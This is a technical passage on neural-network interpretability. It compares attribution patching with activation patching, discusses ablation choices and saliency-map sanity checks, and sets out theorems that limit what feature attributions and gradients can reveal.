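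A more controlled approach is to begin with real photographs. Nguyen and colleagues describe a method that sorts training images into groups and starts a separate search from each group's average image. For a hidden unit, an analyst could choose photographs at several levels of activation, make an occlusion map of the unit for each, and group them by what the important patches contain. In the example, a search that starts from $(0,1)$ stays with feature 2, because a small increase in $x_1$ has no effect there. Its final activation is only 0.5, so an analyst who kept only the best run would miss the response to feature 2. Keeping every run and its activation shows that the unit responds to feature 1 and, at half strength, to feature 2.

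## Whether a hidden unit's gradient score predicts the effect of changing the unit

A hidden unit can respond strongly to a pattern that the rest of the network ignores. To find out whether a unit matters to the output, researchers keep the input the same, change the unit's activation and record how the output changes. They can also estimate this effect from a gradient, without changing the unit. These two results are easier to compare than heat maps, because the gradient score predicts a number that an experiment can measure.

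*Ablation* sets the unit's activation to a fixed value, such as zero or its average over a dataset. *Activation patching* sets it to the value it has on another input. Most of the measurements come from language models, where the second input is usually a prompt that differs in one detail. In the indirect object identification task, for example, the model is given "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Sally" removes the clue that favours Mary over John. The target is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

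### The first-order estimate

Let $M(a)$ be the target as a function of one unit's activation $a$, with the input fixed and all later layers free to react. If $a'$ is the new activation, the measured effect is $\Delta = M(a') - M(a)$. A Taylor expansion around the original activation gives

$$M(a') = M(a) + (a' - a)\frac{\partial M}{\partial a} + \frac{1}{2}(a' - a)^2\frac{\partial^2 M}{\partial a^2} + \dots$$

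Dropping everything after the first-order term leaves the estimate

$$\Delta \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

Researchers call this *attribution patching*. It is gradient times input applied to a hidden unit, with $a'$ as the baseline and the sign reversed. For a component with many activations, such as a whole layer, the score is the sum of the products for each activation.

The estimate is exact if the target changes linearly as the activation moves from $a$ to $a'$. Both small networks in the previous section meet this condition. At $(1,1)$, unit $h_1$ of network A has an activation of 1 and a derivative of 1, so the estimated effect of setting the unit to zero is −1. In network B, the activation is 3 and the derivative is $1/3$, which also gives −1. Setting the unit to zero does lower the output by 1 in both networks, from 2 to 1.

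The table shows three other functions of a unit $h$, two of which include a second unit that reacts to it.

| Output | Change in $h$ | Estimate | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(h, 1)$ | 3 to 0 | 0 | −1 |
| $h + \mathrm{ReLU}(0.8 - h)$ | 1 to 0 | −1 | −0.2 |
| $h + (1 - 0.8h)$ | 1 to 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The function $\min(h, 1)$ is flat at $h = 3$, so the gradient is zero and the estimate misses the whole effect of removing $h$. In $h + \mathrm{ReLU}(0.8 - h)$, the second unit is off at $h = 1$ and doesn't contribute to the gradient. Setting $h$ to zero turns the second unit on, which restores most of the output, so the estimate is five times too large. In $h + (1 - 0.8h)$, the second unit is always on and offsets four fifths of any change in $h$. The derivative includes this offset, so the estimate is correct. Compensation therefore causes an error only when it isn't proportional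 to the change in $h$.

Integrated gradients would give the right answer in all three cases if they followed the unit's own activation from $a$ to $a'$. By completeness, the result equals $M(a') - M(a)$, so integrated gradients and patching must agree on any ordinary network, given enough steps. But each unit needs its own path, so the method takes at least as much computation as patching.

### Why people use an estimate

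Activation patching needs a separate run of the network for every component on every prompt. Attribution patching needs two forward passes, to obtain $a$ and $a'$, and one backward pass, which gives the derivatives for all the components at once. The 2019 language model GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its components (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*), so patching each one takes 32,491 runs per pair of prompts, while estimating them all takes three passes. A model with 70 billion parameters has 2.7 billion possible patching targets if every neuron counts separately at each of 1,024 positions in the text (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*).

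Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates to shortlist components and then patching those. An overestimate then leads to only one unnecessary run, but an underestimate is more serious because it can keep a component off the shortlist, leaving it untested.

### Measured agreement in language models

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared estimated and measured effects for the connections in a small model that completes Python documentation. The agreement was fairly weak, with an $R^2$ of 0.27. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.53, which they interpret as a sign that the estimates are about twice as large as the real effects, but this doesn't follow. If both figures come from the same regression, the correlation is 0.52, so a slope of 0.53 means that the two sets of scores have almost the same spread and the slope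 is low because the correlation is weak.

The outliers provide better evidence of overestimation. When the team gradually moved one activation towards its new value, the target rose at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope overestimated the total change.

Even so, attribution patching was better overall than an algorithm based on activation patching at recovering the connections that researchers had identified by hand. This suggests that a rough estimate can be good enough for shortlisting connections, although Syed and colleagues caution that the hand-made lists are imperfect.

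Hanna and colleagues tested whether a form of integrated gradients that needs little compute does better than the standard estimate. They blended the two prompts in five steps and averaged the gradients, rather than giving each connection its own path. This path differs from the one for patching a single connection, so completeness no longer guarantees that a connection's score matches its measured effect. On six tasks with GPT-2 small, the variant's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with measured effects, and the standard estimate's correlation was always lower. However, the variant's errors were not consistently smaller, and its ranking of all the connections was further from the measured ranking. It was generally better only at identifying the top 50 or so connections. These results are compatible because a few large scores can dominate a correlation.

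Those top connections matter most for finding a *circuit*, a small set of connections that can perform a task when all the others are patched. On a grammar task, the standard estimate didn't give a high score to the connection from the input to the first MLP layer (a layer that processes each position in the text separately). The resulting circuits didn't reproduce the model's behaviour at all until they included 1,000 connections.

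*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement for larger components on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts. The components were the outputs of attention layers, the outputs of MLP layers, and the *residual stream*. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and the residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output. Each cell in the table gives two correlations with activation patching, the first for attribution patching and the second for relevance patching (RelP), a correction explained below.

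| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67, 0.88 | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.55, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73, 0.90 | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.51, 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68, 0.92 | 0.93, 0.97 | 0.72, 0.98 |
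| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |

Attribution patching matched the measured effects of attention outputs well in six of the eight models. It was much less reliable for the residual stream and for most MLP outputs, and in GPT-2 large its MLP scores were essentially unrelated to the measured effects. Relevance patching was better in every comparison except attention outputs in GPT-2 small. But correlations ignore scale, so a correlation of 0.99 doesn't mean the estimates had the right size. The experiment also used a single task with a few sentence templates. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model, both methods agreed poorly with the measured effects.

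### Failures and their corrections

An attention layer uses a softmax to compute the weight it gives each position, and the softmax can saturate. With two positions, the weight on one of them is $1/(1 + e^{-s})$, where $s$ is its score minus the other's. If a patch changes $s$ from 6 to −2, the weight falls by 0.88. The first-order estimate is a fall of only 0.02, because the slope at 6 is 0.0025.

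This problem affects *queries* and *keys*, the activations that determine the attention scores. Kramár and colleagues found many queries and keys with large effects but low estimates in a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. Their correction recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. It takes less compute than two extra forward passes and removed many of the underestimates. They compared rankings but did not test how close the estimates were to the actual effects in size.

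A gradient score can greatly understate a unit's effect when the unit's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a unit raises the target by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10 per cent, the estimated total is 0.01, and the unit ranks too low. Kramár and colleagues correct this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking the later layer in this example gives an estimate of 1.00, so the average can't be close to zero unless the network has very many layers. The correction needs one backward pass per layer. It helps less when the analyst averages over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

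Transformers repeatedly normalise the residual stream, rescaling it to a standard size, and this can make the gradient inaccurate when a patch changes the stream's direction. Take a stream with two values, $(3, 4)$, and a target equal to the first value divided by the stream's length. A patch to $(4, -3)$ leaves the length at 5, so the target rises from 0.6 to 0.8. The gradient predicts a rise of 0.8, four times the actual rise, because it extrapolates as if the length kept shrinking as the second value fell.

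Relevance patching treats the length as a constant, which gives the correct rise of 0.2 here. It also replaces the slope of each activation function with the ratio of the function's output to its input. It needs no more passes than attribution patching, but the analyst must choose suitable rules for each type of model.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traced most of attribution patching's error to how the rest of the network responds to the patch. The curvature of a unit's own activation function was almost uncorrelated with the curvature that produces the error. The paper's correction adds the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, which takes one more backward pass per component. An estimate is flagged as possibly unreliable when this term is more than 0.3 times the first-order estimate. In GPT-2, an attention head known to detect repeated words ranked 7th by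 measured effect but 27th by attribution patching. Its second-order term was 1.32 times its first-order estimate, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

The threshold is better for screening than for diagnosis. On Pythia-410M, it flagged 89 per cent of the components with errors above 50 per cent, but only 36 per cent of the components it flagged had errors that large.

The next table gives the average error for the five components with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of those effects. The multi-step version divides the patch into five smaller changes and corrects each one.

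| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

The second-order correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and task. It made the error much worse for Pythia-410M on indirect objects, where the patches were too large for a single expansion. Smaller steps can help, as in the attention example, where the actual fall is 0.88. Adding the second-order term raises the estimate only from 0.02 to 0.10, whereas using five steps gives 0.92.

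The large errors that remain on factual recall are harder to explain. With enough steps, the estimate should approach the measured effect, but five steps barely improved on one. Zhang and Wang also tried integrated gradients along each component's own path, a method that must converge to the measured effect. On Pythia-410M's indirect-object task, the error was 17.3 per cent with 10 steps and 18.8 per cent with about 40. This suggests that some of the error doesn't come from the approximation. The estimates and measurements may have been for slightly different interventions.

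Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the method's errors are often concentrated and predictable. In one GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80 per cent of the total error. Many errors on a single prompt also have the same sign. The team therefore patched a small, varied sample of neurons, took the median error and added it to every estimate they hadn't checked. They used the remaining patching runs on the neurons with the largest estimates.

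With 256 measurements per layer, this reduced the average error in Gemma-2-9B by 17 to 26 per cent, compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the reduction was 14 to 18 per cent. Reusing errors from earlier prompts was less reliable. It cut the error in average effects by 75 to 79 per cent on factual recall, but raised it by 52 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B on indirect objects.

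Attribution patching gives every component a score of zero if the target's gradient is zero before the patch. Some researchers measure a patch's effect by the KL divergence between the model's original and patched output probabilities. Before the patch, this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero. Syed and colleagues avoid this problem by using other targets. The blended prompts that Hanna and colleagues use also avoid it, because the gradient is no longer zero partway between the two prompts. Adding a second-order term can also help, because the divergence curves upwards from its minimum.

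### Removing channels from image networks

In image networks, engineers use the same first-order estimate to choose which channels to remove to save computation. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) reports that pruning ResNet-101 this way reduced its computation by 40 per cent and raised its classification error only from 22.63 to 22.65 per cent, so the estimate evidently identified many channels that could be removed with little effect. A 77 per cent cut raised the error to 25.84 per cent.

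Pruning results are only indirect evidence about ablation, because engineers usually train a network further after pruning, and the remaining channels can learn to do the work of the removed ones. The gradient score may predict very little about accuracy after this retraining. *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024) found a rank correlation of 0.046, indistinguishable from zero, between the first-order scores of the removed parameters and the final accuracy. A score can accurately estimate the immediate effect of removing a unit without predicting how well the network will recover.

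### Whether the replacement value was fair

Close agreement shows that the first-order estimate approximates the effect of a particular intervention well, but that intervention may be a poor test of the unit. Suppose a unit adds its activation directly to the output, and the activation is always between 4 and 6 and averages 5. On an input where the activation is 5.5, setting it to zero lowers the output by 5.5, and setting it to its average lowers the output by 0.5. The estimate is exact in both cases, so agreement can't show which replacement value makes the better test.

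Zero is a questionable choice here because the unit never takes that value, and later layers may respond strangely to it. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation too aggressive. Maintaining performance required keeping more components than with mean ablation, and some of these may have been irrelevant to the task. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) considers several alternatives, including values from random or deliberately altered inputs and a constant optimised for each component. Since these measure different things, a study should state which one it used and preferably repeat the measurement with another.

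Ablation can also understate what a unit normally does. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that after one attention layer of a language model was ablated, a later layer appeared to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of an attention head that contributes 0.5 directly to the score of the correct word. If ablating the head lowers the score by only 0.2, later layers have made up for the other 0.3. The 0.2 drop correctly measures how much the model depends on the head, even though it is smaller than the head's direct contribution.

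A single ablation can't show how the later layers compensated. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that one ablation can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that always responds in proportion. In the earlier table, $h + \mathrm{ReLU}(0.8 - h)$ and $h + (1 - 0.8h)$ both lose 0.2 when $h$ goes from 1 to 0. Lowering $h$ in small steps shows the difference. The output of $h + \mathrm{ReLU}(0.8 - h)$ falls by 0.2 as $h$ goes from 1 to 0.8 and then stays level, while the output of $h + (1 - 0.8h)$ falls steadily until $h$ reaches 0.

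### What the unit represents

You can't tell what a unit detects from the effect of removing it. At $(1,1)$, removing $h_1$ has the same effect in networks A and B, even though only network B's $h_1$ responds to feature 2.

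## What agreement is evidence for

Agreement between two methods supports an explanation only to the extent that they would have been less likely to agree if the explanation were wrong. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

$$\frac{P(\text{accurate} \mid \text{match})}{P(\text{inaccurate} \mid \text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{accurate})}{P(\text{inaccurate})} \times \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{accurate})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{inaccurate})}$$

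"Accurate" needs a specific meaning here, such as that the dog's head contributes more to the class score than any other superpixel, relative to a grey baseline.

Suppose the explanation has a 50 per cent chance of being accurate, and the two methods match 80 per cent of the time when it is accurate. If they match only 20 per cent of the time when it is inaccurate, a match raises the probability of accuracy to 80 per cent. If shared causes, such as a tendency to highlight edges, make them match 70 per cent of the time when it is inaccurate, a match raises the probability to only 53 per cent.

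| Chance of a match if inaccurate | Probability after a match, starting from 0.50 | Probability after a match, starting from 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 70% | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The last column is often the relevant one for hidden units, because a unit has many possible descriptions and any particular one starts with a low probability. In the bottom row, a match is equally likely whether the description is right or wrong, so it leaves the probability unchanged. The same is true for pairs of methods that must agree on any network.

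More images help if each one gives the methods a new chance to disagree. If the chance of a false match is 70 per cent, ten independent matches in a row raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.79, about as much as a single match does when that chance is 20 per cent. But a shared tendency to highlight edges affects every image, so the matches aren't independent, and a thousand of them may provide little more evidence than one.

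### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists had a similar problem when they measured traits such as anxiety with both questionnaires and interviews. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued that two measures of the same trait should agree (convergent validity), but that this isn't enough. Measures of different traits should also disagree, even when they use the same method (discriminant validity). If an anxiety questionnaire correlates as well with an intelligence interview as with an anxiety interview, the agreement between the two anxiety measures has little to do with anxiety.

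In 1981, the philosopher William Wimsatt called a result robust if several independent methods lead to it, and warned that robustness can be an illusion when the methods share an unnoticed assumption.

Campbell and Fiske's check can be applied to attributions by treating each class as a trait. Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a cat, and an analyst uses both methods to explain each class score. The table gives made-up correlations between the patch scores.

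| | LIME, "dog" | LIME, "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, "dog" | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients, "cat" | 0.54 | 0.58 |

If a study reported only the 0.60, this would look like good agreement. But the integrated gradients map for "dog" matches LIME's map for "cat" almost as well. If the two integrated gradients maps also correlate at 0.75 with each other, the method affects the result more than the class does. The comparison needs classes whose evidence lies in different places, because a model could legitimately use the same patches to identify two breeds of dog. For hidden units, the analyst can compare maps of two channels on the same photograph.

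The scores that researchers use to grade maps need the same scrutiny. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a measure can give consistent results without measuring the right thing. They compared a score based on changing pixels one at a time with a score based on removing the most important pixels cumulatively. Both are supposed to measure faithfulness, but across 10,000 images their correlation was 0.00 for SHAP maps and no higher than 0.34 for any method.

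### Randomisation tests

An accurate saliency map of a trained network should change when the network loses what it learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests based on this idea.

The first test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and compares the new map of an image with the original. It randomises the layers cumulatively from the output downwards, and also one at a time. The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it is over 95 per cent accurate on them. The network can only do this by memorising the shuffled labels, so a map that stays the same can't be explaining the relationship between images and their true labels.

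The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, barely changed as the weights were randomised. Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results on an Inception v3 network. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomised, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores remained fairly high. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

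Taking absolute values can produce this contrast. Suppose 80 per cent of an image's pixels are black, with value 0, and two unrelated networks give each pixel a random gradient that is equally likely to be positive or negative. Multiplying by the input gives every black pixel a score of 0 in both maps. Although the gradients are unrelated, the rank correlation between the maps is then about 0.98 for absolute scores, compared with 0 for signed scores.

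For the same reason, gradient times input and occlusion with black fill can agree closely on the absolute ranking of pixels, whatever the network has learned.

Edges in the image can also make the two methods agree. Adebayo and colleagues worked out the gradient for a tiny network that slides one 3-by-3 filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter results covering that pixel are positive. The same ones are positive throughout a plain region, but this changes at an edge, so edges stand out even if the filter is random. LIME with mean-colour filling also tends to favour detailed patches, though for a different reason, so the two methods could match on an untrained network.

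To estimate how much agreement comes from such causes, an analyst can compare the trained network's gradient map with the LIME map of a randomised network. If these agree nearly as well as the trained network's own gradient and LIME maps do, the original agreement is weak evidence of what the network learned. Running both methods on the same randomised network is less useful, because they may agree there by both accurately describing a random function.

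### Criticisms of the tests

A saliency map can stay similar after a network's weights are randomized even if the method does not ignore the weights. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task confounds the result. Each image in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, shows one digit on a black background. A trained network's map should highlight the digit, but a random network also responds to it because the image contains nothing else. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) similarly treats a failed test as a fact about one combination of method, network and task.

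To separate the two possibilities, Yona and Greenfeld deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete. This network's guided backpropagation maps clearly differed from those of a random network, even on complete digits. The method therefore depends on the weights in at least some cases. This is only weak evidence in its favour, because a map can depend on the weights and still describe them badly.

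Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, have two further objections. One is that noise passes the test. Adebayo and colleagues' measures include structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images. Part of its formula is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If a method simply drew random noise, the covariance would be about zero and the similarity very low, so the method would get nearly the best possible score. The plain gradient's good result may therefore be partly due to its graininess.

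Their other objection is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no change to the layers above can make the output respond to it, so a faithful map should ignore the grass both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores remained significantly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should remain similar too. This objection doesn't apply to a test that randomises every layer, though the noise objection still does.

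Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients on an occlusion test, although it did worse on a randomisation test. This shows that the two tests measure different things. It doesn't show which is the better guide, because the ranking in an occlusion test depends on how the test removes features.

### Responses to the criticisms

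Some researchers modified the methods to pass the randomisation tests. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) presents a version of gradient times input whose maps change much more than the ordinary version's when the weights are randomised. For a network trained on shuffled labels, the ordinary map still showed the outline of a handwritten 3, but the modified map did not. Given the noise objection, a larger change alone is not evidence that a map is more accurate.

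Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, make the test more precise by adding a pass threshold, and extend it to LIME. They randomise one layer at a time, compute 1 minus the SSIM between the old and new maps, and average over layers and images. A method counts as sensitive if the average is at least 0.01. They regard sensitivity as necessary for faithfulness.

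A threshold makes results easier to compare, but 0.01 is lenient. Suppose a method's map changes by 0.20 when one layer of a 17-layer network is randomised, and not at all when any of the others is. The average change is 0.012, so the method passes. LIME could also pass without any change to the network, because two runs with different random masks may well differ by more than 0.01. Comparing the change after randomisation with the difference between two runs on the original network would fix this.

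These criticisms limit what the tests can show. A map that hardly changes when the network's behaviour changes completely can't support claims about what the network learned in training. If the map changes a lot, that rules out only this fault.

### Tests with a planted answer

A direct way to check a map is to train a network on a task it can solve only by using a known feature. Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to images of digits, then trained one network to identify which shape, if any, had been added and another to identify the digit. Both reached 99 per cent accuracy. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the added shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

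They also built a harder task from small photographs. Each image combined two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the object from the first group of five classes. The objects were paired at random, so the second object didn't help predict the label. Both methods highlighted the relevant object for the trained network, but they highlighted both objects for a random network and for one that hadn't been trained on this task.

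This agreement is good evidence that both methods can distinguish a used object from an unused one. It is weaker evidence about finer detail, because the task determines which object matters but not which of its pixels the network uses. The results are mainly example maps. The second network was only about 77 per cent accurate, so its mistakes may have had other causes.

Explanation methods can fail even on much simpler tasks. In Katakam's 2026 experiment with a four-pixel shape, only comparison with the planted answer showed which map was best; the deletion test did not.

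Planted tests could also measure how often two methods match when the explanation is wrong, which the probability calculation needs. Suppose the gradient map is right on 100 of 200 planted images. LIME matches the map on 80 of those 100, and on 70 of the 100 where the map is wrong. The two methods then match on 150 images, and the explanation is right on 80 of them, or 53 per cent. Each method's accuracy alone doesn't show how often they match when the explanation is wrong, because two methods that are each right half the time may fail on the same images or on different ones.

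It is less clear how well the number would transfer to an ordinary classifier. Tomsett and colleagues tried generating images with known correct maps, but they had to use very simple networks, and the results did not carry over to more complex ones. Planting a feature in a network with the same design as the classifier, trained on similar photographs, would only partly solve this problem.

### When complete attributions do no better than guessing

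Some explanations can't be used to answer a question, however accurately a program computes them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Here, a method is linear if, when the network is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

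The theorem concerns questions about how the output behaves when one feature changes within some range around its current value. Would raising the feature raise the output? Does the output respond to the feature at all? It has these conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value.
- The baseline lies at least partly outside the range in question.
- The family of possible networks is rich enough to include any behaviour of interest inside the range, joined to straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size qualify.

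Under these conditions, any rule that answers such a yes-or-no question from the attribution alone has a limit: the accuracy it can guarantee when the answer is yes and the accuracy it can guarantee when the answer is no add up to at most 100 per cent. A coin flip also guarantees a total of 100 per cent.

The idea of the proof is to use a network that depends on only one feature. Completeness then fixes that feature's score at $f(x) - f(x')$, whatever happens between the two points. Take an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, and two functions that both equal 0.5 at 0 and 1 at 1:

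| Function | From 0 to 0.8 | From 0.8 to 1.2 | Score | Effect of raising the feature from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Rises from 0.5 to 0.8 | $x$ | 0.5 | Output rises |
| Second | Rises from 0.5 to 1.2 | $2 - x$ | 0.5 | Output falls |

A score of 0.5 does not identify the function the network computes, because changing the value at the baseline can produce any score without changing the behaviour near the input.

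Adding SHAP to integrated gradients doesn't distinguish the two functions, because every complete and linear method gives them the same scores. Occlusion and LIME don't distinguish them here either, because with a zero baseline both methods compare the outputs at 1 and 0 and return 0.5 for each function. An analyst could run all four methods, find perfect agreement and still not know what happens when the feature increases.

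The plain gradient does separate the two functions, since it is 1 for the first and −1 for the second. But this improvement comes from measuring something different, not from two methods agreeing. The gradient at 1 also doesn't show how a function behaves over the whole range from 0.8 to 1.2, because the function could rise in a tiny interval around 1 and fall everywhere else in that range.

Complete attributions can still be useful despite the theorem. In the example, 0.5 correctly describes what happens if the feature goes to its baseline, but it is a mistake to use it to answer a question about smaller changes.

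Bilodeau and colleagues also give a result for randomly drawn functions rather than worst-case ones. For functions of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, the sign of a complete attribution at $x = 1$ differs from the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. The result assumes that $X^n$ averages between 0.5 and 1 over the baselines $X$. It also seems to need baselines that average zero, because with $n = 2$ and a single baseline of 0.77, the signs differ only about 2 per cent of the time.

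### When gradients are informative

Gradients have a theorem of their own. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much an explanation narrows down what the network could be. Let $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ be all the functions in some family that give the observed output at $x$, and $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ those that also give the observed explanation. The explanation is *informative* if

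$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$$

where $R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the functions in a set can fit random labels on $n$ random inputs.

If the family contains all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1, the gradient is uninformative. The proof starts with a function that fits the random labels as well as possible. One can bend this function in a tiny neighbourhood of $x$ until it has the required gradient, without changing its value at any of the $n$ inputs. The functions with that gradient can therefore fit the labels as well as the whole family can. The same is true of the family of functions that are almost linear but may have tiny, steep ripples.

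The gradient becomes informative if its size and rate of change are both limited. A limit on its size alone is not enough. If $\beta$ is the limit on the rate of change, the straight-line prediction at distance $r$ from $x$ is off by at most $\beta r^2/2$. Suppose the slope is 1 and $r$ is 0.1. With $\beta = 2$, the output must rise by between 0.09 and 0.11. With $\beta = 1{,}000$, it could fall by 4.9 or rise by 5.1. The gradient counts as informative in both cases, because the definition requires only some reduction in complexity, but in the second case it barely narrows down the output at that distance.

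This result may seem to contradict Bilodeau and colleagues, who hold that the gradient reliably answers questions about small enough changes. How small the change must be depends on the function, and someone who sees only the gradient doesn't know that size. Bilodeau and colleagues state their result as if one size works for a whole family of functions, which can't be right if the family is rich, because some function in it will be flat at $x$ and rise steeply just beyond.

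This theorem still applies when a second method is added, as long as the family includes every differentiable function. LIME runs the network on, say, 1,000 altered images. Even if the analyst saw all 1,000 outputs and the gradient, a differentiable function could match them all and still take almost any values on other images. SHAP uses information from a much larger region, but Günther and colleagues prove that it is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. It becomes informative when the depth is limited and there are enough random inputs.

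Knowing that the explanation is stable does help. If the gradient changes at no more than a known rate throughout a ball around $x$, the gradient is informative even for a family in which only its size is bounded. The bound on the rate has to hold for all pairs of points in the ball, so checking 50 noisy copies of a photograph supports the claim but doesn't prove it.

### Trained networks are not arbitrary functions

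Both theorems cover functions that training may never produce. People who use explanations can reasonably reply that a network trained on photographs has regularities that let us generalise from a few measurements, as we do with most physical systems. The theorems don't rule this out, but they show that the conclusion must rest on those regularities and not on the explanation alone.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested the reply on networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method's attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, typically within a tenth of the feature's range on either side. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME that adds Gaussian noise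 did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

This is a serious result for anyone who uses SHAP or integrated gradients to decide which way to change a feature. It is less damaging to heat maps, because the features were single pixels, which have little effect on their own. The experiment doesn't show how well superpixel scores predict the effect of removing an object.

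The smoothness that would make gradients informative is also hard to assume, because an ordinary ReLU network has creases where its gradient jumps, and no limit $\beta$ holds across them. Günther and colleagues note that ordinary image networks often have noisy gradients, while networks trained to resist small adversarial changes often have gradients that people can interpret. This fits the theorem and suggests that agreement is more informative about some networks than others. People can also deliberately build models whose explanations mislead, so agreement is weaker evidence when a model's supplier has something to hide.

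A specific question is often simpler to answer by querying the network directly than by using an attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs, as many as 20 default LIME explanations use, are enough to test whether ten pixels affect the output. If a 5 per cent change to the pixels can alter the output by more than 1 per cent, the test detects this over 90 per cent of the time, and it never gives a false alarm. The guarantee assumes a known limit on how steeply the output can change with the input, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

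### A ladder of claims

How strongly agreement supports a claim depends on the claim. Suppose a channel's gradient map and occlusion map both highlight dogs' eyes, and someone concludes that the channel detects dogs' eyes. The table lists five claims that this conclusion might involve, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | What agreement adds | Test that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The scores are stable | A little, since two very unstable maps would rarely match | Rerun each method with new random seeds and slightly altered photographs |
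| The eyes matter to the channel on this photograph | Some, if the methods could have disagreed and the match beats the controls | Replace the eyes with several realistic fillings and record the activation |
| The channel responds to dogs' eyes | Some, if the match holds on many varied photographs | Add eyes to new images and remove them, after predicting the results |
| The channel responds to nothing else | Almost nothing | Search widely for other images that activate it |
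| The network uses the channel to recognise dogs | Nothing | Ablate or patch the channel and measure the class score |

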